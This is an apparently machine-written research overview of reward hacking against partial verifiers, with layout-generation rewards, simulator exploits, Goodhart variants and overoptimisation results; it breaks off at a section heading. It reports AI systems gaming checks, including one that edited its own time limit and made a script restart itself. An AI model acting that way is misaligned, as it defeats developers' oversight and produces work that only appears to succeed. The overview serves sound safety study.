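# Reward hacking of partial verifiers, and the use of ensembles, randomised probes, held-out checks and human review against it

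## Partial verifiers, and how collision, navigation and budget checks are gamed

Many machine-learning systems learn from a score. An automatic check grades each output, and training makes outputs with high grades more likely. If the check covers only part of what people want, grades can rise while the outputs stay poor or get worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Proposed remedies include combining different checks, drawing tests at random, keeping some tests out of training, and having people review a sample of the results.

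Such a check is usually called a *verifier*, a procedure that takes a task and an output and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) define it as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. The context holds the goal and the robot's observations. The candidate can be one short movement or a complete control policy, and the score can be a yes or no, a single number, several numbers or a probability distribution. Most of the checks below are what Wan and colleagues call rule-based, meaning that someone wrote the criterion before the run and a program applies it. Such checks take little compute and are repeatable. But according to Wan and colleagues, a high score from one is good evidence only when the written criteria, the estimates of the state of the world and the assumptions about physics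 all represent the task accurately.

### Furnishing a room

A system that furnishes rooms might take a floor plan and output a list of objects, each with a category, position, size and orientation. Three programs then grade the list. A collision check tests whether any objects overlap, a reachability check tests whether a person could walk up to each object, and a cost check tests whether the total price is within budget. Each is a *partial verifier*, meaning that it tests only some of the requirements for a good room, so some bad rooms pass.

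The list comes from a *policy*, which is the model being trained. Given a floor plan, the policy defines a probability distribution over layouts, and each run samples one layout from it. The *reward* is the number that the verifiers return for that layout. The *optimiser* is any process that searches for layouts with a high reward, such as reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, or a loop that samples a hundred layouts and keeps the best.

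An empty room passes all three checks, because no two objects overlap, there is no object that a person cannot reach, and the bill is zero. An output like this, which the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task, is a *hack*, and the *hacked share* is the fraction of accepted outputs that are hacks. Measuring that share requires a *strong check*, a more reliable and usually more expensive test of the same output, such as an interior designer looking at a picture of the room. Training may produce thousands of layouts, though, and nobody can pay a designer to look at them all, so cheaper checks are used instead. The three checks measure quite different things, yet the empty room passes them all. It would also pass a fourth check of the same sort, such as a check that no furniture sticks out through a wall.

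When the model is a language model and automatic checks supply the reward, the training goes by the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Two of the systems below use a method for it called *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same task, scores each of them, and restates each score relative to the group:

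$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training then makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a group has eight layouts. Seven are properly furnished but have small overlaps, and each scores −0.4. The eighth contains a single chair and scores 1. The group average is −0.225, so the room with the chair gets an $A$ of about +2.65 and the furnished rooms get about −0.38 each. The update moves the policy towards rooms with a single chair. One sparse room in the sample is enough to cause this, without any intention to cheat.

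### A published collision reward

The numbers in that example are invented, but the reward has a published counterpart. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, fine-tune diffusion models, which are generators that start from random noise and remove the noise in steps until a picture remains, or in this case a bedroom layout. One of their rewards is a *non-penetration reward*. The model describes a scene as a set of slots, and a slot can carry the label "empty". The reward program skips the empty slots and the ceiling fixtures, then puts a box with sides parallel to the axes around every remaining object. For each pair of boxes it measures the overlap along the three axes and takes the smallest of the three as the penetration. With $P$ as the sum over all pairs,

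$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P = 0 \\ -P & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An empty room has no pairs, so the sum is zero and the reward is 1, the highest value the formula allows. A room with only one bed also scores 1, and so does a bedroom with only ceiling lamps. These scores follow from the published formula, but Neupane and colleagues do not report seeing any emptied rooms.

The reward jumps to 1 when the last overlap is removed, which makes deletion more attractive than it looks. If a layout's only fault is a one-centimetre overlap, the reward is −0.01 (taking metres as the unit), and deleting one of the two objects raises it to 1. Moving the object by a centimetre would raise it just as much, but could cause another collision, which deletion cannot. The boxes also encourage deletion. The box of a chair pushed under a table overlaps with the table's box on all three axes, so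 the formula penalises an arrangement that any designer would accept, and deleting the chair removes the penalty.

The restraints on training, rather than anything in the reward, probably kept the rooms furnished. The model began as a generator of bedrooms from 3D-FRONT, a dataset of furnished rooms, so its early samples would mostly resemble furnished bedrooms, and an optimiser can only reinforce what it samples. Neupane and colleagues left the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. They also updated the model at only 5 of its 20 denoising steps at first, then at 10, 15 and 20. They argue that sparse updates preserve more of the original model's variety. These restraints slow a drift towards empty rooms but don't rule it out.

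Two other features of the paper look like safeguards but do not affect this reward. Neupane and colleagues compare the mix of furniture classes in generated rooms with the mix in real ones, but only for evaluation. They also deduct 5 points for a missing bed and another 5 for a missing television stand, but as part of a different reward, which they train separately.

### Three kinds of hack

The empty room passes because no rule says that a bedroom needs a bed. The cost check can illustrate this cause and two others. A requirement can be missing from the check, as when cardboard boxes fit any budget and no rule mentions quality. A requirement can be present but measured too loosely, as when the program treats a blank price field as zero and the policy fills the room with unpriced items. Or the measuring apparatus can be open to exploitation, for instance because the policy can write to the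 price list. These causes correspond roughly to the conditions that Wan and colleagues place on trusting a rule-based check, since wrong criteria, wrong estimates of the state and wrong physics each allow a different kind of hack. A missing requirement needs a new term in the score, a loose measurement needs a tighter one, and a faulty apparatus needs to be fixed or moved out of the policy's reach.

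### Requirements that nobody wrote into the check

Neupane and colleagues' other room reward gives an observed case. It pays for a television stand in front of a bed:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(d - d_{\text{ideal}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + \max(0,\; o \cdot v)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two pieces, $o$ is the direction the bed faces, and $v$ is the direction from the bed to the television. The formula doesn't include the rest of the furniture, so a wardrobe could stand between the bed and the screen without lowering the score.

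Neupane and colleagues trained on this reward alone and then measured the share of objects in collision. It was 53.87% before fine-tuning. It rose to 63.39% with DDPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models; to 64.06% with B²-DiffuRL, a refinement of DDPO; and to 59.20% with their own method, iADD. They compared the methods at the same level of reward and reasonably present the figures as evidence that iADD hacks less than the other two. But collisions still rose by more than five percentage points under iADD, so it reduced the damage without fixing the omission in the reward. Some of these collisions will be harmless, because the measure uses the same kind of box.

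The best evidence on the sparse room itself comes from *Learning an Interior Layout Policy in a Domain Specific Language Action Space* (2026), by Lu, Zhang and colleagues at the online retailer Alibaba. They train a language model with 4 billion parameters to furnish rooms. The model writes short commands, each of which places one object relative to a wall or to an object already in the room, and an interpreter turns the commands into coordinates. They first train it with supervision on about 9,000 example rooms, then with GRPO on 1,000 rooms, using eight candidate layouts per room and a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model. The reward is the average of five scores between 0 and 1, which cover collisions, staying inside the room, keeping doors and windows clear, reachability, and plausibility, including whether the main piece of furniture suits the type of room.

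Two of the five carry an extra factor:

$$r_{\text{collision}} = (1 - o_{\max}) \cdot \min\left(\frac{n}{7},\, 1\right)$$

$$r_{\text{reach}} = w \cdot \bar{a} \cdot \min\left(\frac{n}{7},\, 1\right)$$

In the collision score, $o_{\max}$ is the largest overlap between two objects that exceeds a tolerated threshold, and $n$ is the number of objects. In the reachability score, $w$ is 1 if at least 99% of the free floor forms one connected area and 0 otherwise. $\bar{a}$ is the average share of free floor on the sides from which people use the objects. Lu and colleagues call the last factor an anti-hacking penalty, meant to stop the model from avoiding collisions by placing too few objects.

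Without the factor, a bedroom containing only a sensibly placed bed can score 1 on all five counts. The factor cuts its collision and reachability scores to 1/7 each, which lowers the average to 0.657. After supervised training, the model averaged 0.685 on a test set of 60 real rooms. By simple arithmetic, stripping a typical room down to its bed would therefore raise its score by about 0.315 without the factor, but lower it by about 0.028 with the factor.

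The evidence that the model stripped rooms is indirect, because Lu and colleagues publish no object counts. They trained a second version without the count factor and scored it on the same test rooms. Its collision score was 0.778, against 0.967 for the version with the factor, and its reachability score was 0.737, against 0.958. They infer that the unpenalised model tends to place fewer objects. They take the inference no further, but the scores give it some more support. By their definitions, both scores include the count factor, and both fell by roughly a fifth, about as much as they would if a typical room had shrunk to five or six objects. The three scores that don't include the factor rose slightly, by two to four rooms out of 60, which sparser rooms would also explain, because they hold fewer objects to misplace. More actual collisions could still explain part of the drop. Lu and colleagues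 probably observed a real exploit, and adding the factor probably fixed it.

The third case concerns deleting objects from an existing world. *VibeWorlding* (Ning, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment in which a model that handles text and images builds and edits three-dimensional worlds, using five tools to retrieve, add, rotate, move and delete objects. Some tasks have a known correct result, such as removing the statue closest to an altar. For these, the reward is the fraction of requested edits that the final world satisfies, within tolerances such as half a metre for a moved object and 5 degrees for a rotated one.

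A fraction of this kind does not score anything else in the world. Ning and colleagues point out that a model could delete the surrounding objects so that any placement is free of collisions. To prevent this, they compare the world before and after the edits against a list of permitted changes derived from the task. A request to move an object allows one removal at the old position and one insertion at the new one, while a request to rotate an object allows neither. If the comparison finds any other change, the reward for the whole task is zero, however many of the requested edits succeeded.

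The designers seem to have foreseen this exploit rather than observed it. Ning and colleagues describe no training run in which a model cleared the ground to earn reward, but they did find unrequested deletions when they reviewed failed tasks by hand. In one task, a model was told to add a tree beside a chest. It did so, but also deleted a large tree that was already there. They attribute this to a poor understanding of what was in the scene, which is plausible because the failures they inspected include those of commercial models that had never trained on this reward.

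The rule is also limited to the 1,710 tasks, out of 6,828, that have a known answer. The rest are open-ended requests such as "make it feel more lively", for which nobody can list the permitted edits in advance. For these tasks, the reward depends on geometric checks for collisions and floating objects and on a language model that judges the result against written criteria.

An empty room would also earn a small reward in those open-ended tasks. A world built from nothing must pass five checks to earn the full reward of 1: collision, height, ecological plausibility, fulfilment of the request, and sensible use of the object library. Untrained models almost never pass all five, so Ning and colleagues give partial credit of $0.2 \cdot d/5$ for passing $d$ of them. They keep this credit at or below 0.16 so that it does not become a goal in itself. A world without objects would pass the first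 three checks, because each fails only if it finds a misplaced object, and would earn $0.2 \cdot 3/5 = 0.12$. It cannot earn much more, because the judge is instructed to give a very low mark to a result with no objects.

### Requirements measured too loosely

Adding a term to the score fixes an omission, but the new term can also be an imprecise measure. Lu and colleagues' factor counts objects. Their 29 categories include murals, wall lamps and pendant lamps, which take up no floor space but count as much as a wardrobe under the current formula. The easiest way to reach seven objects may be to place a bed and six things on the walls and ceiling. Nobody has reported that the model does this, and the room would at least still need the bed to score well on plausibility. The threshold also penalises some rooms that need no more furniture. Most rooms in the training data hold between 5 and 12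 objects, with an average of 7.67, so a small room that properly holds five can score no more than 0.71 for collisions and the same for reachability. Adding two unnecessary objects would raise both limits.

Collision checks are loose because they tolerate some overlap, and VibeWorlding, by Ning and colleagues, states how much. Like Neupane and colleagues, they put boxes around objects and measure the overlap. They then subtract half a metre of slack on each axis and report a collision only if at least 10 cubic metres of overlap remain. A double bed of 2 by 1.6 by 0.6 metres takes up less than 2 cubic metres, so the check would pass it even if it stood entirely inside a wardrobe or another bed.

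Ning and colleagues defend the tolerance by arguing that objects in a believable world touch and interlock all the time, as when a fence post goes into the ground or a roof sits on its walls. A check that flagged every contact would be nearly impossible to pass, and it would reward a model for placing as few objects as possible. Designers who can adjust only the tolerance must therefore choose whether to make it easier to game the check with overlapping objects or with a sparse world. To avoid that choice, they need a second term, such as Lu and colleagues' object count or Ning and colleagues' judge of whether the world meets the request.

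Models often failed even this lenient check. Collision was the weakest of six measured abilities in every model Ning and colleagues tested, including after reinforcement learning, with pass rates of 59% to 68%. A loose check can therefore accept bad outputs while rejecting many others, so a low pass rate alone does not show that a check catches the errors that matter.

They also applied a strong check, a blind study with art annotators. Their best model scored 59.3% on the automatic score and 47.2% with the annotators, while Gemini 3.1-pro, a commercial model from Google, scored 42.7% and 13.3%. The difference is not a clean estimate of the hacked share, because the annotators also failed a world if the model's closing message claimed an edit it had not made, and the automatic score gives partial marks on tasks with a known answer. The automatic score and the annotators agreed on 83.4% of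 individual cases.

Boxes can also be inaccurate because they ignore rotation. The listing of the non-penetration reward takes each object's class, position and size as inputs, but not its rotation. Implemented exactly as listed, the reward gives a sofa standing at 45 degrees the same box as a sofa flush with the wall, so the corners that stick out fall outside the box. Lu and colleagues avoid this particular error by using boxes that rotate with the object.

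Learned verifiers are also imprecise, and their gaps are harder to predict. For images, Neupane and colleagues use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They warn that for the caption "chicken playing chess" it may give a high score to a picture of cooked chicken next to a chessboard, because both chicken and chess are present and the score depends very little on the relation the caption describes.

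### Flaws in the measuring apparatus

Some of the oldest documented hacks exploited the simulator rather than the scoring rule. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects many of them, as anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated animals by selection. In one, simulated creatures were selected for how well they moved. The simulator computed the physics in separate time steps, and between two steps a body part could sink into the floor before any collision registered. At the next step, the simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the body out with force. Creatures evolved to exploit this push, which gave them energy from nowhere. Distance travelled was a reasonable measure and was recorded accurately, but the simulated physics was flawed. Shorter time steps reduce this error but slow the simulation.

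The clearest measurement of the damage comes from robot navigation. Habitat is a simulator in which software agents learn to find their way through scanned buildings. In the version used for a 2019 research competition, an agent that walked into a wall at an angle slid along it, as characters do in many video games. A real robot that hits a wall generally stops. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy, and ran nine navigation models both in the copy and on a robot in the actual room. The correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was 0.18, so the models' ranking in the simulator was a poor guide to their ranking on the robot. Kadian and colleagues attribute the gap largely to sliding, which the agents had learned to use for shortcuts through spaces that a robot cannot pass. After they tuned the simulator's settings,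 including sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844.

Sliding fits better here than under missing requirements, although the success score did lack a penalty for touching a wall. Making walls stop the agent removes the shortcut without adding a term to the score, whereas a contact penalty would leave the false physics in place for the next agent to find.

In both simulators, the exploit stayed inside the simulated world. A budget check can fail more directly if the system under test can edit the program that enforces the budget. *The AI Scientist* (Sakana AI, 2024) describes a system in which language models propose research ideas, write and run the experiment code, and write up the results. When some experiments exceeded the time limit set by the developers, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of trying to make the experiments faster. In another run, it added a command that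 made the script start itself repeatedly.

Extending the time limit was a hack in the sense that the check passed but the requirement failed. No training had rewarded the system for beating this limit, whereas the Habitat agents' training had reinforced sliding over many attempts. A capable language model with write access and a failing experiment was enough. Sakana AI recommended running such systems in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files, programs and the network. For the time limit, this means using a separate process to keep the time and stop the experiment, running where the system cannot write.

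## Why optimising against one check makes its errors grow

A check that misses some faults can still be useful for inspecting professionally furnished rooms, because few designers hand in an empty room. It becomes much less reliable once an optimiser searches for rooms that pass. The economist Charles Goodhart described this effect in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, where he wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

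In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which this happens. *Regressional* Goodhart arises because an imperfect measure mixes the goal with noise. Picking the highest-scoring room out of a hundred selects partly for quality and partly for luck, so the room will probably be a little worse than its score suggests, though still better than most. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves outputs into a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary bedrooms, fewer overlaps between pieces of furniture may well go with better design, but minimising overlaps can lead to a room with no furniture.

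*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the measure but not the goal, as when a teacher raises grades and nobody learns more. The AI Scientist's edit to its own time limit was an example. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. In a story from colonial India that may be legend, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the money. Regressional Goodhart alone only makes optimisation less useful than it looks. The other mechanisms can make further optimisation harmful, and they often occur together.

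### Omitted requirements that compete for resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove how bad outcomes can get when the measure omits something a person values. In their model, the person values $L$ attributes of the world, but the measure covers only $J < L$ of them. More of any attribute is better, but each uses some of a limited resource, so they cannot all increase without limit.

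If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on a measured attribute and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the users' limited attention. The measure counts only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each (invented values), the total is 16. As the optimiser shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are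 at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. The measured part rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

This kind of loss is not always catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee that total value eventually drops below any given level requires two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result then applies to any optimisation algorithm, but it describes only the end of the process, not how soon the damage starts.

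Furnishing a room fits the model fairly well. The three checks reward free floor space and unspent money, and furniture uses up both, so optimisation ends with an empty room. Leaving a quality out of the measure does no harm in this way if that quality does not compete with anything the measure includes. For example, a check that ignores the sofa's colour leaves the colour to chance.

### Which proxies are hackable

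A reward that stands in for the true one is called a *proxy*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. With $J$ as the average reward that a policy earns, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

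They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on that proxy while being worth less to the owner.

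The two-room proxy is safe only as long as the robot makes fixed choices. If the robot can also act at random, a policy that is worse for the owner can score higher on the proxy. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen every day earns 1 point from the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom on a random 60% of days, and nothing on the others, earns an average of 1.2 points from the proxy but is worth an average of only 1.2 to the owner.

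Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same holds for sets containing only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Training by gradient descent usually varies a model's probabilities continuously, so the finite result usually doesn't apply, and almost any partial verifier will be hackable.

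A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking, because the definition counts every reversed pair of policies, including pairs that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters how the proxy would rank that. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, which starts from a base policy such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

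### The overoptimisation curve

Whether a hackable proxy causes damage, and how soon, is an empirical question. The standard early measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of *reward models*, which are learned verifiers that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold score to track its real performance.

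They used two optimisers, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original model. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

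Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the damage that builds up later. Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each optimiser. For both optimisers, the gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

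Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

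They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. The experiment's biggest weakness is that the gold standard was itself a model, so the curves don't show any difference between its scores and people's preferences.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results for these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their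 formula, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

### How hacks gain on correct outputs

Gao and colleagues studied learned scores on a continuous scale, but in RLVR the verifier often gives only a pass or a fail. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out how hacks spread in that case. They keep the verifier fixed and divide all possible outputs into three groups: correct outputs ($G$) and hacks ($H$), both of which the verifier accepts, and rejected outputs ($N$). The policy produces an accepted output with probability $p$, and $q$ is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. Every accepted output earns 1 and every rejected one earns 0, so the average reward is $p$ and does not depend on $q$.

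They model training as *gradient flow*, which means that the model's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises $p$ fastest. Acceptance therefore never falls. The hacked share can move either way, and it grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

Here $s_G$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of correct outputs fastest, and $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the corresponding directions for hacks and rejected outputs.

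The term containing $q$, which Moya and colleagues call *hack bias*, is never negative. The policy learns from its own samples, so if most accepted samples are hacks, most of the reinforcement goes to hacks, and the next samples will contain more of them.

The other term is *leakage* from correctness to hacks. It is positive when a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct outputs. For example, a model that learns to leave more space between pieces of furniture will produce fewer rejected rooms, but this may favour sparse rooms even more than good ones. Leakage can also be negative. If good rooms differ from rejected ones mainly in having a sensibly placed bed, learning to place beds favours good rooms over empty ones. Negative leakage can outweigh hack bias and make the hacked share shrink.

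A growing hacked share does not by itself mean fewer correct outputs, because total acceptance is growing too. Correctness falls only when the loss from the changing mix exceeds the gain from rising acceptance:

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

### A worked example with three outputs

The smallest case has a single prompt and three possible outputs, one from each group. The policy has an adjustable number, called a *logit*, for each output. An output's weight $w$ is the exponential of its logit, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. Language models use this rule, called *softmax*, to turn scores into probabilities.

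Suppose that the policy starts by producing a correct output 5% of the time, a hack that the check accepts 30% of the time, and a rejected output 65% of the time. Under gradient flow, the logit of each accepted output rises at a rate equal to its own probability times the probability of rejection. The hack's logit initially rises six times as fast as the correct output's, even though both earn a reward of 1, because the policy produces the hack six times as often.

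In this example leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows whenever hacks make up more than half of the accepted outputs. At the start they make up 30 of the 35, or 86%.

Two quantities stay constant throughout the flow:

$$\frac{1}{w_G} - \frac{1}{w_H} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_G \cdot w_H \cdot w_N.$$

If the starting weights equal the starting probabilities, the first is 20 − 3.33 = 16.67 and the product is 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.00975. Any later value of $w_H$ then determines the other two weights. When $w_H$ reaches 1.15, for instance, $1/w_G$ is 16.67 + 0.87 = 17.54, so $w_G$ is 0.057 and $w_N$ is 0.149. The weights add up to 1.356, and the probability of a correct output is 0.057/1.356, or 4.2%. Other points on the path follow in the same way:

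| Accepted | Correct | Hack | Rejected | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% | 85.7% |
| 60.3% | 5.8% | 54.5% | 39.7% | 90.3% |
| 82.1% | 5.0% | 77.1% | 17.9% | 93.9% |
| 89.0% | 4.2% | 84.8% | 11.0% | 95.3% |
| 98.2% | 1.9% | 96.3% | 1.8% | 98.1% |

At first both accepted outputs take probability from the rejected one, and correctness rises to nearly 6%. As rejected outputs become rarer, more of the hack's gains come from the correct output. The weight of the correct output cannot exceed 1/16.67, or 0.06, while the weight of the hack grows without limit, so correctness tends to zero. The reward rises throughout, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the decline.

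The path rises and falls like Gao and colleagues' curves, but for a different reason. The verifier made the same mistake about the same output throughout, and only the frequency of that output changed. The optimiser never moved towards unfamiliar outputs on which the check was less accurate.

The starting mix determines the outcome. If the policy starts with 30% correct outputs and 5% hacks, the two columns swap, and the same faulty verifier would do little harm because only 4.2% of outputs are hacks at 89% acceptance.

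Real models do not have a separate logit for each output, so the threshold need not be one half. Moya and colleagues also simulated *contextual bandits*, which are tasks with a single choice per situation. When the hacked share started at 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start. The hacked share grew when it started at 30%, which could not have happened in the three-output example.

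They then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and wrong digits before it, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying a hint is probably easier to learn than applying the rules, which would have favoured the hack. The result confirms that the mechanism works in ordinary training with sampled data, but it does not show how often hacks take over elsewhere, because the experimenters both taught the hack and put it in the prompt.

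### Errors that do not lead to hacking

Some errors, such as random ones, do not grow under optimisation. Suppose a verifier passes each bad output with a probability of 10%, independently each time. Bad outputs then earn 0.1 on average and correct ones earn 1. No bad output earns more on average than any other, so training does not push the policy towards any particular mistake.

For continuous scores, Gao and colleagues analyse the case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so this kind of noise cannot explain why true reward fell in their experiments.

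However, the noise must not produce extreme errors too often. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how likely very large errors are. With a long tail, a hard enough search finds outputs that score high mainly because of a very large error. Further optimisation then becomes useless or, in some cases, harmful. The errors of a fixed program are also rarely random in the required sense, since an empty room passes the collision check every time.

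An error also does no harm if the policy never produces the output it affects, but that output is more likely to appear as the search gets larger. Lu and colleagues' furnishing model generated 8,000 layouts in one pass through its training rooms. A hack with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 55% chance of appearing at least once in that many samples, and a 99.8% chance in 60,000, the size of Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment. Whether the hack then gains ground depends on how it scores. In the three-output example, a hack that is rarer than the correct output loses ground, but a hack that scores higher than everything else in its group, like the room with a single chair, gains ground from its first appearance.

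Finally, an error may leave the ranking intact. A check that scores every room 0.2 points too high doesn't change how policies compare with each other. Uneven errors are less safe, even if they preserve the ranking. Suppose three rooms are worth 0, 0.4 and 1, and a check scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that produces the worst and the best room equally often has an average score of 0.5 and an average value of 0.5. Always producing the middle room instead raises the score to 0.9 but lowers the value to 0.4. A fully optimised policy would still produce the best room, but training might pass through worse policies first.

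Even that protection disappears when a hack ties with the correct output. The verifier in the three-output example gave both the same score, and that was enough for correctness to fall towards zero.

### Three limits on what one verifier can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot guarantee that a developer will notice the problem during training and correct it. They define the record to include every prompt, output, verdict, parameter setting and gradient, but no information about correctness beyond the verifier's own verdicts.

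Detection fails because two situations can produce the same record. In one, every accepted room is good, while in the other, the sparse accepted rooms are hacks. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so training with the same random choices proceeds identically. An alarm based on the record will therefore go off in both situations or in neither. Adding randomness to the alarm does not help, because its detection rate when there are hacks still equals its false-alarm rate when there are none.

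Knowing that some accepted outputs are hacks is not enough to identify them. Two situations can again have the same record even though every accepted output that is correct in one is a hack in the other. Any guess about a particular accepted output is then right in one situation and wrong in the other, so any method of guessing from the record has at least a one-half probability of being wrong in at least one of them.

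A good correction to the training would make hacks less likely without making correct outputs less likely. No correction that uses only the record can guarantee this, because when the roles of hacks and correct outputs are reversed, as above, a change that removes hacks in one situation removes correct outputs in the other.

Limiting how far training moves the policy does not solve this problem. For instance, if the KL divergence from the original policy stays below 0.02, the probability of a hack cannot change by more than 10 percentage points. This bound is useful if the original policy rarely hacked, but it does not determine whether the probability rises or falls.

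All of these results assume that the verifier has no *false negatives*, meaning that it accepts every correct output. Any decline in correctness therefore cannot be caused by the verifier rejecting good work. The accepted outputs are also all the correct ones plus the hacks, so if the number of hacks falls and the number of accepted outputs does not, the number of correct outputs must rise.

Real checks often break this assumption by rejecting correct outputs. Neupane and colleagues' collision reward, for example, penalises a chair for standing under a table. The hacked share of accepted outputs still grows under the same condition. The three limits also still hold, because allowing false negatives only adds to the situations that look the same in the record. But fewer hacks at the same acceptance rate no longer necessarily mean more correct outputs overall, because the number of correct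 outputs that the verifier rejects may be falling at the same time.

The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every situation compatible with the verdicts, but a monitor may still succeed on a particular task if its designer knows something about that task. For example, a designer who knows that a bedroom needs a bed can rule out the possibility that the empty rooms are correct. More verdicts from the collision check cannot replace this knowledge, because the extra information must concern correctness and distinguish between situations that the check treats alike. Moya and colleagues get this information from audits, which supply the true labels of some accepted outputs, and use the labels to correct the training.

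## Three views on what to do about a check that can be gamed

Moya and colleagues proved that a verifier's own verdicts cannot separate correct outputs from the hacks it accepts, so a developer needs some other safeguard. Researchers disagree about which. Some would combine several kinds of check and leave the final decision to people. Others would search the check for loopholes and close them before using it in training. A third group doubts that any affordable set of checks can cover everything people want, so they would limit the optimisation or change how training works. A developer can borrow from all three, but time and money spent on one are not available for the others.

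### Combining checks and leaving acceptance to people

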